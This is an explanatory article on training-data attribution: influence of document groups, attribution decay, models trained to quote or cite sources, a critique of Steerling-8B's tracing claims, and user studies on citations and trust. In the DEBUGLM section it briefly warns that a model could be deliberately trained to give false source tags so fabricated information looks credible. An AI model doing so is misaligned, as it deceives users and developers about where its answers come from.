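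This follows from defining influence as the effect of removing a document. But it shows only that the model could do without any one document, not that it could do without all of them. A candidate who wins an election by 1,000 votes would have won without any particular supporter, but still needed supporters.

### A fact stated in 1,000 documents

Suppose 1,000 documents state that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, and the model's answer depends only on how many of them were in its training corpus. In an invented formula, with k as the number of these documents,

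probability of "Warsaw" = (k + 1) / (k + 100)

With no such documents, the model gives Warsaw a probability of 1 per cent, the same as a random guess among 100 cities. With all 1,000 documents, the probability is 91 per cent.

| Documents removed | Probability of "Warsaw" | Rise in loss | Sum of the individual influences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.0% | 0.00009 | 0.00009 |
| 500 | 83.5% | 0.086 | 0.045 |
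| 900 | 50.5% | 0.59 | 0.081 |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 4.51 | 0.090 |

Each of the 1,000 documents supports the answer, but the leave-one-out influence of every one is almost zero. Removing them all raises the loss by fifty times the sum of their individual influences, because each influence is measured with the other 999 documents still in the corpus. If the corpus had included only one of the 1,000, that document's influence would have been 0.68, more than 7,000 times as large, even though its text would be the same.

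Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, correct the sum by adding an interaction for every pair of documents in the group. The interaction is usually positive if both documents push the model in similar directions. For a group of near-copies, the sum grows in proportion to the size of the group, while the correction grows with the square of that size. In tests on small classifiers, the corrected estimates agreed better with the results of retraining without the group. But such corrections work best for modest changes. In the invented example, a quadratic approximation gives 0.18 for the effect of removing all 1,000 documents, which is closer than 0.09 but still far from 4.51.

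### Which documents belong in the group?

The source of a passage may remain in the corpus even after researchers delete every exact copy. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages for *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. Given the first half of a 50-token passage, a model with 1.6 billion parameters completed the second half word for word for 151,598 passages. The researchers then deleted all exact copies of such passages and retrained the models from scratch, but the new models still completed up to 40 per cent of them.

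They picked a few of these at random, searched the corpus, and always found near-copies that the filter had missed. When they deleted any text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage, the share fell to about 1 per cent. The remaining passages were mostly predictable, such as counting in Roman numerals. An exact match found by a text search may therefore have had no influence of its own, because the model would have learned the same words from near-copies.

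For facts, the group is harder to define. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) took a partly trained model, altered documents in the next portion of its training data, and repeated that portion of pretraining. To test how a model learns that Paris is the capital of France, they would alter documents that mention both Paris and France. Such changes make facts harder to learn, but Nadkarni and colleagues conclude that these documents are not the only reason the model learns them. This fits Sindlinger and colleagues' finding that a new model still knew most of the facts after the supporting sentences were removed.

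A model can also learn a grammatical construction from sentences that do not contain it. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" might help it learn to write "The boy hurt himself". *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) tests this with 15 grammatical patterns and five models. It reports that, in all 75 combinations, removing the most influential group of indirect examples lowered accuracy more than removing a random group of the same size. Influence methods can therefore find a group that matters even if no single sentence in it matters much.

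### Attribution decay in image generators

Dai and David Gifford, a professor at MIT, studied diffusion models, which produce an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. They wanted to know what a model would have produced without a certain training image, but retraining for every image would have taken far too long. Instead, they built each model as an ensemble of many small components, each trained on a different part of the data. To remove an image, they switched off every component trained on it. The remaining components form a model that was never trained on the image, so comparing its output with the full ensemble's does not rely on an influence formula.

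The researchers removed single images, all the works of one artist, or all the photographs of one person from the training data. *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (Yavuz, 2026) reproduces an example in which the training data came from 744 artists. The researchers generated one picture with the full model and 744 alternatives, each with one artist's work removed.

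For each generated image, they measured the distance to the most different alternative, which they call the counterfactual radius. It is the most that any one removal could have mattered. They trained 24 ensembles on datasets of 256 to more than 160,000 images, and according to MIT the radius shrank as an inverse power of the size of the dataset:

radius ≈ c / nᵃ

Here n is the number of training images, and c and a are constants. If a were one half, going from 256 to 160,000 images would shrink the radius to 1/25 of its original size. Dai and Gifford call this shrinkage attribution decay. They observed it whether they compared pixels or meaning, and also when they removed the same share of the data at every training set size.

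The researchers trained 1,282 separate models to rule out that switching off components caused the decay, and found it again. Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources*, a trade blog's account, adds that these models used small sets of handwritten digits, so the evidence for large datasets comes from the ensembles. The ensembles produced images about as good as those of conventional models, but removing a training image might still affect an ordinary generator differently. Kaptur also reports that in models trained on tens of thousands of images, the most similar training image was almost never the cause of the output.

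Removing all of an artist's works from the training data may leave traces of them behind. Yavuz asked whether a generator could imitate David Hockney's painting *A Bigger Splash* without having seen any of Hockney's work. Dai called such cases speculative but thought such imitation possible if the data contained traces of the painting, such as parodies. In that case, removing the originals could not reveal all of Hockney's influence on the generator.

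### Does the decay carry over to text?

MIT calls it an open question whether attribution decay also occurs in language models. The reasoning about redundancy carries over, since a model trained on thousands of documents containing a fact does not depend on any one of them for it. *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning* (2024) makes a similar prediction for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It predicts that an example's contribution should shrink towards zero as the dataset grows, but at a rate that can differ between examples.

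A document's influence on a factual answer depends less on the size of the corpus than on how many other documents could take its place. Adding a billion pages about other subjects doesn't give the model a second source for the title of an obscure dissertation. If only one page states the title and the model has learned it, that page may be an identifiable source even in a huge corpus. Kalai and Vempala observed that larger collections also contain more facts that appear only once.

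The method would be hard to apply to today's assistants. They are not ensembles of this kind, so nobody can switch off the parts that saw a certain document. Researchers would also have to measure the probability of an answer, because an answer such as "Warsaw" cannot change slightly, as an image can, and most removals would leave it unchanged even with a small corpus.

Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, did this for single passages of text. They trained 32 small models on 2.5 billion tokens. At step 200 of 9,536, they either left the training data unchanged or inserted one of two 194-token passages or a string of random characters into one row. Models with the same random settings were identical until then. Fifty steps later, the models trained on a passage predicted it better than the others did. Their loss was lower by 0.039 for a passage about an invented person and 0.044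 for one about a real person.

At the end of training, Speck and Shepard could not detect either difference. This is good evidence of decay only for the invented person, for whom the final test could have detected a difference of 0.025. For the real person, it could detect only differences of 0.079 or more, so it would have missed even the original effect. This decay also differs from redundancy, because the invented person appeared nowhere else in the corpus and no other document could replace the passage. The model had apparently forgotten most of it. When a model forgets a document, the document loses its influence, but the model also loses the ability to answer from it.

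### Answers that follow from a procedure

A model can give an answer that it did not take from any document, because it learned how to work the answer out. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) compared such answers with factual ones. The researchers used EK-FAC to rank 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, half of them wrongly, and 40 simple mathematics questions, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line.

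They then looked for the correct answer in the 500 most influential documents for each question.

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

For 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, the sample did contain the result of at least one step, such as 7 − 4 = 3, but the documents containing it did not rank among the most influential. The influential documents more often showed a method. For all 20 slope questions, the top 100 documents for the larger model included code or formulas for calculating a slope. A document's influence on one slope question also predicted its influence on the others, while different factual questions mostly depended on different documents.

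For the same amount of information in the answer, individual documents usually had less influence on answers to reasoning questions than on answers to factual ones. In the larger model, however, the highest-ranked documents held a slightly larger share of the total influence for reasoning questions, so lower influence per document does not mean that influence was more evenly spread. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a fact may need to appear many times in the training data before a model memorises it, which would spread the influence over more documents. They also warn that the difference in shares may be noise.

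The sample held only 2.5 billion tokens, so it may have missed rare documents with much more influence on reasoning. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, because the documents they found were clearly relevant and the tasks were very simple. They also left out post-training. Nobody seems to have repeated the study directly, but *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) found a similar pattern with different models and tasks. Pretraining documents had the most influence on trivia questions, less on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and the least on translation.

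### Variation between training runs

Training involves chance, because developers usually start from random parameters and shuffle the data. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits and changed only the order of the first two images of a 1. One of these images had a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower score when it came later.

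A single retraining run cannot separate the effect of removing a document from the effect of chance. Averaging over many runs helps but takes a lot of compute. One experiment in *LoRIF* trained a small model 2,550 times to measure the effect of removing just 50 examples.

An average can also hide differences between examples. Panda and colleagues imagine that removing one example always raises a model's accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten. Both have the same average effect, so which is more influential depends on whether someone plans to train once or pick the best of many runs. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring how an example changes the whole range of possible results. In one of its tests, removing an example changed the average prediction only modestly but made the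 predictions vary much more between runs.

The choice of method adds further uncertainty. *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) compares the training images that different methods rank highest for image generators, and reports that almost no two methods shared more than 35 per cent of them. A document that one method ranks as influential may be missing from another method's list, even if the model is the same.

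### When another model wrote the training text

Developers also train models on text that other models wrote, such as example answers or rewritten web pages. Suppose a tracing tool finds one of these texts, and it states that Curie was born in Warsaw. The text matches the answer, supports it, and may have influenced it. But to find where the text's claim came from, the user would have to trace it again through the model that wrote the text, and that model's training corpus may be unpublished.

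How much this matters depends on how the second model produced the text. If it rewrote an encyclopedia article and the developers recorded which one, the user can go back to that article. If it generated the text from its weights alone, there may be no such article. It could have generated a false birthday that appears nowhere in its own training corpus, and once developers train a new model on that text, the new model's corpus contains support for the false date. Multiple texts from the same model are also not independent sources, even if each is worded differently.

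Text from another model usually stays fixed during training. In reinforcement learning, removing one of a model's own attempts would change its later attempts, so the meaning of removal is less clear. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) counts such changes in later data as part of the influence to be measured.

### What a user checking a fact needs

A user can still check a fact with one reliable supporting document, whether or not that document shaped the model. Verification may be easiest in the case of 1,000 documents, where attribution looks hardest, because the user can choose the most trustworthy one. A developer who wants to remove a false belief from a model has a harder task, because they must find all the documents behind it.

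An answer that the model worked out may have no supporting document, but the user can still check the facts it depends on. If a model says that Curie was older than Einstein, the user needs only one reliable source for each birth year (1867 and 1879) to confirm it.

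## Can a model be trained to quote or name its sources?

A user could confirm Curie's and Einstein's birth years more easily if the model itself gave a source for each. Models have a poor record of citing sources from memory. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) mentions studies from 2023 and 2024 in which chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Bard invented up to 91.4 per cent of their references. Of the references that did exist, 24 to 46 per cent were misattributed. Newer models may do better.

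Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) argue in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* that models have trouble naming their sources because standard pretraining does not teach them to connect what they learn with where they learned it. References also follow a fixed pattern of names, title and year, so a model can make up a convincing one.

### Rewarding word-for-word quotation

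Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, trained models to quote more from Wikipedia. Their method, quote-tuning, needs no human ratings:

1. The model writes several answers to each of 20,000 questions that people had typed into Google.
2. A program measures how much of each answer occurs word for word in Wikipedia.
3. For each question, the program picks two answers of similar length, one of which quotes clearly more than the other.
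4. Preference optimisation trains the model to favour the answer that quotes more.

The measure is

quotation score = 25-character strings in the answer that occur in Wikipedia / all 25-character strings in the answer

The strings overlap, so the first covers characters 1 to 25 and the next covers characters 2 to 26. Scoring thousands of answers takes many lookups, so the program speeds them up with a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add a string from Wikipedia, the program uses several fixed formulas to compute positions in the row from it, and sets the bits there to 1. To test a new string, it computes positions in the same way. If any of those bits is 0, the string was never added. If all are 1, it almost certainly was, although other strings occasionally set the same bits by chance. The filter stores no text or addresses, so it can confirm a quotation, but the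 user needs a text search to find the article.

| Task | Before | Best of 32 answers | After quote-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google questions | 34.9% | 50.4% | 54.5% |
| Reddit questions, a type absent from the tuning | 26.8% | 37.6% | 41.4% |
| Continuing a Wikipedia passage | 25.7% | 47.9% | 59.2% |

The largest gain, 130 per cent, was for continuing Wikipedia passages. For answering questions, which is closer to what users do, the gains were 56 and 54 per cent. Having the original model write 32 answers and keeping the one with the most quotation achieved much of the improvement without training, but this takes far more computation per answer.

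In one example, the researchers asked who had won the most MVP awards in the NBA. The original Llama 2 model named LeBron James, "with 4 championships", and in the same sentence ranked Bill Russell behind him with five MVP awards. After quote-tuning, the model correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, and much of its answer came word for word from Wikipedia. On TruthfulQA, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 46.6 to 51.5 per cent. Scores on each of four tests of general ability fell by less than two points.

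A quotation is easy to check because a program can compare two strings without judging what they mean, and an invented quotation will not match. Readers still need to verify short quotations, although Zhang and colleagues argue that they need to verify only the rest of the answer. The phrase "was born in Warsaw, Poland" is 26 characters long, so it would count as a quotation even in a false sentence about Einstein. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the score does not distinguish many short quotations from a few long ones. Even a long quotation may be out of date or concern someone else with the same name.

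A quotation also does not prove that the model learned the words from Wikipedia, since other sites copy its articles. Meta does not publish Llama 2's training data, so Zhang and colleagues could only presume that it includes Wikipedia.

### Attaching names to documents

Khalifa and colleagues developed source-aware training, which teaches a model to name a document instead of quoting it. They continued pretraining a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 100,000 short documents about invented people. Each document combined facts about two to four people and had an identifier made from their surnames. For example, "bro-goo-aus-joh" identified a document about people called Brown, Goodwin, Austin and Johnston. They then used half of the documents to fine-tune the model to answer questions and add the right identifier, and tested it on the other half.

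The position of the identifier mattered greatly. When it appeared once, at the beginning or end of a document, the model could rarely name the document behind a single fact. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that the model had linked the identifier with the document as a whole. With the identifier after every sentence, the model answered 88.8 per cent of the questions correctly, and its first choice of document was right for 47.3 per cent of those. But the repeated identifiers added about 80 per cent more tokens to the training text and made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose. A compromise put the identifier only at the end and had the model recite the rest of the document before naming it. This harmed the model's predictions less but made every answer longer.

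The model also needed training on each document several times, with the sentences in different orders. Copying a fact into other documents helped the model answer questions about the fact, but not cite its source.

### Training in both directions

The invented biographies were simple, and each fact appeared in only one document. Huang and colleagues tried the idea on about 390 million tokens of more realistic text: Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and invented documents whose contents a model could not already know. They used the documents' titles as identifiers. Putting the identifier after every fact had worked for the biographies but hardly helped here.

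They therefore had other models write two kinds of exercise from the documents. In the first, from source to fact, the question names a document and asks about something in it. In the second, from fact to source, the answer combines passages from several related documents and gives the right title after each statement. The exercises came to 2.75 billion tokens, seven times as many as the documents. The researchers trained the model on the documents and exercises, then fine-tuned it to answer questions with citations. When the model writes a citation, the program restricts it to titles in the corpus.

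The table gives citation precision, the percentage of citations that are correct, for two sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model.

| Documents | 7B, title at the end only | 7B, with exercises | 3B, title at the end only | 3B, with exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 24.1 | 30.9 | 17.1 | 23.9 |
| Web pages | 8.9 | 29.3 | 7.1 | 19.7 |
| Scientific papers | 2.4 | 32.6 | 1.1 | 20.0 |
| Invented documents | 2.4 | 24.4 | 1.8 | 10.5 |

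The largest gain, 30.2 percentage points, is for the 7-billion-parameter model on scientific papers, where precision rose from 2.4 to 32.6 per cent, though about two citations in three are still wrong. A model with 14 billion parameters did better, with precision of 40.9 per cent on Wikipedia and between 30.8 and 34.8 per cent on the rest. The figures for papers and invented documents may be slightly too low, because a citation counts as correct only if it names the one document behind the question, even if another document also supports the answer.

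Restricting the model to real titles prevents invented references, but the model can still cite the wrong source. This error may be harder to notice than an invented reference, because the user can look up the title and find that it exists.

The gain on Wikipedia is small because a model can often guess an article's title, which is usually the name of its subject. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 20.0 per cent on Wikipedia without any training on the documents. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 23.0 per cent on Wikipedia and zero on web pages and papers. The comparison puts GPT-4.1 at an unfair disadvantage because the researchers could not restrict its answers to real titles, and a language model had made up some of the web pages' titles for the experiment.

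Huang and colleagues trained a model on the invented documents alone to find out how much of the improvement came from guessing. For each question, they ranked all the titles by how closely each resembled the question and its answer. Precision was 55.9 per cent when the right title was among the easiest to guess and 40.0 per cent when it was among the hardest. Guessing therefore helps, but the model had also learned which document contained which fact.

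Recognising a document is much easier for a model than citing it. The model trained with exercises named the right document 95.2 per cent of the time when shown the whole text, but only 54.2 per cent when given just a question and its own answer. Showing another model the documents and titles more often, without exercises, raised its recognition of whole documents from 27.0 to 74.6 per cent, but the share of its own answers for which it named the right document fell from 7.8 to 6.0 per cent.

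Precision was still rising when the exercises reached 16 times the length of the documents, so more training would probably raise it further. Covering a full corpus would take a lot of compute. At seven times the length of the original text, exercises for Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens would total about 41 trillion tokens. Khalifa and colleagues suggest reducing the compute needed by teaching citation only for sources known to be reliable, such as Wikipedia. That would suit verification well, since a user gains little from a citation to an anonymous web page.

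### Naming a dataset instead of a page

*DEBUGLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to report which dataset its answer came from. Each training example appears both as an ordinary question and answer and as a version with a debugging token before the question and a dataset tag after the answer. A developer can later add the token to any question to get a tag along with the answer.

They tested this on two models with 8 billion parameters and five post-training datasets, including medical questions, questions about invented authors and harmful requests. The models gave the right tag about 96 per cent of the time. But a separate classifier with 1 billion parameters, trained to sort texts by dataset, was right about 98 per cent of the time. It had no access to the larger models' parameters, so it could only recognise what each dataset's text looks like. The larger models may do much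 the same when they tag a medical answer with the medical dataset.

Mo and colleagues reject this explanation. They turned questions from two of the datasets into multiple-choice questions, so the model answered with a single letter. The model still usually gave the right tag, while methods that compare the output with the training data failed. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a single letter gives those methods almost nothing to compare. The tagging model still had the question as input, and a medical question is easy to recognise in any format.

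Other questions required facts from two sources. The models named both sources more than 99 per cent of the time, but the test was lenient. Each model had ten attempts and passed if both tags appeared anywhere among them.

A dataset tag is useful to developers, who often fix or remove a whole dataset at once, but it doesn't give a reader a page to open. Even if OLMo 2's corpus of 3.2 billion documents were split evenly among a million tags, each tag would cover 3,200 documents. Mo and colleagues tried at most 199 tags, one for each invented author, and they describe scaling to millions of sources as an open question. Their tags also cover only the five post-training datasets, so no tag is right for a fact the model learned in pretraining. They warn that someone could deliberately train a model to give false tags, which would make fabricated information look credible.

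### Steerling-8B and the claim to trace every token

Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, in February 2026. The company's announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), calls it the first interpretable model that can "trace any token it generates" to the prompt, to concepts that people understand, and to its training data. The announcement also refers to the training data that "drove the output". However, the accompanying demonstration showed only how the concepts in each passage of output were spread across collections such as Wikipedia, and did not identify any specific document.

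The company later added a search for individual passages. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the technical paper, describes how it works:

1. A separate, smaller model turns each of 11 billion chunks of training text into an embedding of 1,024 numbers.
2. Steerling-8B's output is divided into chunks too, and a program averages the model's internal numbers over each chunk.
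3. A small network converts this average into an estimate of the embedding that the separate model would give the same chunk.
4. The program returns the training chunks with the closest embeddings, along with their web addresses.

This is an embedding search of the training corpus that works on chunks rather than single tokens. The third step makes the result depend less on Steerling-8B than the announcement suggests. If the small network worked perfectly, the search would return the same documents as if the separate model had processed the output directly, regardless of what produced the text.

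Guide Labs acknowledges in the paper that the search looks for similarity rather than causation, and calls the result a scalable proxy for influence. Its published accuracy figure, 96.8 per cent, is the share of test chunks that the compressed index found again among its top ten results. The figure does not measure whether the chunks support an answer or influenced it.

In one example from the paper, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock, and the model warns that doing so brings "systemic risk". That is the wrong term, because systemic risk threatens a whole financial system, while the main danger of owning one stock is that the company does badly. The three training passages shown all have a similarity of 0.96. One is about the risk of missing a good time to enter the market, one gives general advice about reasonable risks, and one is about someone with $500,000 in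 stocks who could borrow against them. All three are about money and risk, but none of the excerpts supports the model's statement or would help a reader notice the mistake.

Guide Labs describes tracing less carefully in its other publications than in the paper. *Alignment Without Retraining* refers accurately to tracing outputs "semantically to the closest training documents", but it also refers to tracing harmful outputs "directly to their training sources", which is inaccurate. Adebayo (2024), in *Interpretable Intelligence*, an essay that the company's chief executive updated in March 2026, promises "full training data traceability". In June 2026 the company began offering the model to invited users in a product called Clarity. Plant and Guo (2026), in *Introducing Clarity*, write that current AI systems cannot trace their output to training data and that Clarity fixes this. A user who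 reads only these descriptions could easily mistake a passage that resembles an answer for the source of that answer.

Outside criticism of Steerling-8B has focused on its concepts. The model routes most of its predictions through about 33,000 labelled concepts and many more unlabelled ones. A short forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to match such labels could make it look interpretable even if the labelled concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. Guide Labs reports that removing everything that bypasses the concepts made little difference on several tests, which suggests that the concepts affect the output. This result does not establish whether the labels fully describe the concepts. The post does not discuss the search for training text.

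### Testing whether a citation shows the origin

A model writes a quotation, title or tag one token at a time, just as it writes the claim it is meant to support, so either can be wrong. A Bloom filter or a list of real titles can show that the source exists, and a reader can open the source to see whether it supports the claim. Neither check shows that the model learned the fact from that source.

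In the experiment with invented biographies, a correct citation identified the origin of a fact only because no other document stated it. If 1,000 documents state that Curie was born in Warsaw, a citation to any of them is correct, even one that had no influence on the answer. A model trained with the exercises of Huang and colleagues may also link a fact to a title because an exercise put them together, even though it had already learned the fact in its original pretraining.

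A better evaluation would use facts that two documents support but that the model could have learned from only one. Researchers could write two pages, A and B, that state the same invented fact. They would train one copy of the model with the fact deleted from page B and any exercises based on it, and another copy with the fact deleted from page A and its exercises. Someone who checks the citations against the complete pages would accept either title, but each copy could have learned the fact only from the page that still stated it during training.

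The researchers could repeat this with 100 pairs of pages and count how often each copy cites the page it learned the fact from. If a copy cites that page 95 times, its citations are good evidence of where it learned the facts. If it always cites one of the two pages but picks the right one only 50 times, every citation supports the claim, but none is evidence of where the model learned it.

For real facts with many sources, the researchers could retrain the model twice, once without the documents it cites for a fact and once without an equal number of supporting documents it does not cite. If the citations reflect influence, removing the cited documents should lower the probability of the answer more than removing the others. The researchers would have to remove whole groups, because removing one document out of 1,000 would hardly change the answer, whether or not the model cites it.

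## Do people judge claims better when shown sources?

A source helps a user only if they open it, read it correctly and are willing to change their mind. No published experiment seems to have measured whether tracing an answer to its training data makes people better at telling true claims from false ones. Nguyen and colleagues (2024) knew of no earlier work on training data attribution that had asked users what they need. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes between an explanation's faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what the model computed, and its utility, which is whether it helps people reach their goal. Research on influence has focused mostly on faithfulness.

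The evidence on whether tracing helps people judge claims is indirect. It comes from experiments that gave people Wikipedia passages, web links or documents about a disputed claim. Most of these sources were relevant, but documents found by tracing often are not, so tracing may well help people less than these experiments suggest.

### Passages or an explanation

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. The claims came from a game in which players write statements to fool other players, and checking each one required at least two sentences from Wikipedia. One group saw only the claims. Depending on the group, the others also saw the ten most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs, an explanation ChatGPT wrote from those paragraphs, both the paragraphs and the explanation, or ChatGPT's arguments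 for and against the claim.

ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, judged 78 per cent of the claims correctly. The table shows how often people judged claims correctly when ChatGPT's explanation was right and when it was wrong.

| What people saw | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
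| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

Over all claims, people judged about equally well with passages (73 per cent correct) and explanations (74 per cent), compared with 59 per cent when they saw only the claim. They were much faster with explanations, taking 1.0 minute per claim instead of 2.5 with passages. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than with no help.

If p is the share of claims on which the model is right, explanations beat passages on average when

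0.87p + 0.35(1 − p) > 0.79p + 0.54(1 − p)

which means p must be above about 0.70. (The threshold is rough, since each group had only 16 people.) A good model easily exceeds this on ordinary questions, so a user who checks everything might do better on average by reading its explanations. A user who checks only the claims that look wrong is in a different position, because the model is probably right about fewer of those.

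When people saw the passages as well as the explanation, their accuracy on claims with wrong explanations rose only from 35 to 43 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. They evidently read the passages, since they spent 2.7 minutes per claim. People who saw only the passages judged 54 per cent of these claims correctly.

When people saw only an explanation and correctly rejected it, they had most often noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, one explanation stated that it was false that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then named a place in Massachusetts where he died and a cemetery in New York where he was buried. People who also saw the passages mostly relied on those.

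Reading the passages also led to errors. When people with both kinds of help wrongly rejected a correct explanation, they had misread the evidence in 38 per cent of cases and had too little evidence in another 29 per cent. One person looked for support for the false claim that the Bee Gees went on tour eleven times, found only a couple of tours, and still judged the claim true.

The ten passages contained all the necessary evidence for 81.5 per cent of the claims, and people were much less accurate on the rest. Tracing would leave readers without the evidence more often. When Chang and colleagues searched C4 with TrackStar, the top ten results included a supporting passage for only about half of the facts.

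### Links that most people leave closed

Chatbots usually offer links, which take more effort to read than passages on the same screen. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight yes-or-no questions each, with answers from an invented assistant called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to real and relevant web pages, both, or neither. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

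| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study, which explains why wrong answers seemed more convincing than right ones when they came without links or an explanation. People agreed with right answers more often than with wrong ones only when the answers came with links. Adding an explanation to the links removed most of this benefit, as agreement with wrong answers rose from 68.2 to 76.9 per cent.

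Links also made people more confident in their answers, even when those answers were wrong. When the model gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding links raised people's average confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, though more than two thirds of them still answered incorrectly.

People opened at least one link in only 22 to 28 per cent of the cases where links were available, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a link still answered incorrectly most of the time, but they were correct more often than those who didn't (37.0 per cent compared with 24.2 per cent). Part of this gap may be because more careful people open links.

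Other studies also found that people seldom check references. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) found that ChatGPT users hovered over about 22 per cent of references and clicked on about 12 per cent. Both rates were below 25 per cent on every system tested, yet most users were satisfied with the answers. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 303 people checked citations in 9.8 per cent of the answers that had them. The study counted a citation as checked if someone moved the mouse over it, which displayed its web address.

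### Trust in sources nobody has read

In an experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants typed in their own questions and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers without sources. A program then searched Google for pages related to the finished answer and attached one or five of them as citations. Some participants instead saw citations taken at random from other participants' questions, and some saw none. Like the program, tracing tools look for documents only after the model has answered.

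Citations raised people's trust in an answer, and one citation raised it about as much as five. Random citations raised it less than relevant ones. When people checked a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than an answer without citations (7.55 versus 7.73, a difference that could be due to chance). People generally trusted answers less when they checked citations, but it is unclear which caused which, since people may check an answer because they already doubt it.

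For *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 American adults search answers on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. References raised people's trust and their willingness to share the answer, and the effect was the same when the references were invented, broken or otherwise invalid.

The two results may differ because the bad references looked different. A random citation from someone else's question can have a web address that is plainly about another subject, whereas an invented reference can look right until someone tries to open it. Neither study measured whether people judged the answers correctly. It can be reasonable to trust an answer more because it can be checked, but people whose trust rises just as much when the link is broken are not responding to evidence.

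OLMoTrace highlights matching text whether or not the answer is true, so a false answer can have as many highlights as a true one. For example, it showed matching documents for the false biography of Simon Willison. If people react to highlights as they do to references, the tool could make them more confident in true and false answers alike.

### Evidence next to the claim

People read far more evidence when it is close at hand. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed each of 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, along with an AI system's verdict and its stated certainty. Two evidence documents for each claim were one click away in the same window. Sixty-four per cent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any.

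One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating as much energy as went into building it. The evidence showed that this came from a shortened quotation. According to the full quotation, a badly placed windmill might never generate that much energy, but one on a good site could do so in three years or less. A search for the wording of the claim could easily return the shortened quotation without the correction.

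Participants could use the AI's verdict or choose to do more research. They used correct verdicts 73.4 per cent of the time and wrong ones 35.7 per cent of the time, so they turned down most wrong verdicts but also more than a quarter of the correct ones. The task differed from that of Kim and colleagues, whose results look much worse, because participants who chose more research did not have to decide whether the claim was true. Every group had the evidence, so the experiment cannot show how much of the caution came from reading it.

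Warren and colleagues did vary the explanation that came with the AI's verdict. Some people got the AI's reasons for its verdict, some got its reasons for being uncertain, and some got no explanation. This made no detectable difference to how often they accepted wrong verdicts. However, 83 per cent of those without an explanation opened every document, compared with 55 and 57 per cent of the other two groups.

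People probably read the documents so often because they were close at hand, but the study's design may also have encouraged it. The task was explicitly about fact-checking, unlike asking a chatbot an everyday question, and the explanations referred to the evidence. In early trials that simply asked whether a claim was true, people often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI. Warren and colleagues changed the question and set a limit of five minutes per claim, partly to draw attention back to the AI.

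Warren and colleagues left out the names of the sources to avoid bias, but many participants wanted to see them. Some tried to judge a document's reliability by its style or by whether it included statistics. Statistics are a poor substitute for a source's name, because anyone can put numbers in a false statement.

### What people want to know about training data

Interest in training data seems to depend on a person's job. None of the ten people whom Nguyen and colleagues interviewed had heard of training data attribution. Six were developers, who saw data as the main way to improve a model and faulty data as a common cause of errors. The other four used AI systems at work but didn't develop them. Two of them had little interest in the training data, and another was curious about how the system worked but too busy to look into it. Yet these users struggled to know when to trust the system,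 which is the problem verification is meant to solve.

Some interviewees wanted a list of training examples to help them find faulty data, while others wanted examples similar to the case in front of them. Finding similar examples is closer to matching than to measuring influence. In the later survey, 31 developers examined errors made by a bird classifier and a credit-scoring model. They clearly preferred to see ten training examples at once, the largest number on offer, but did not agree on how to measure an example's effect.

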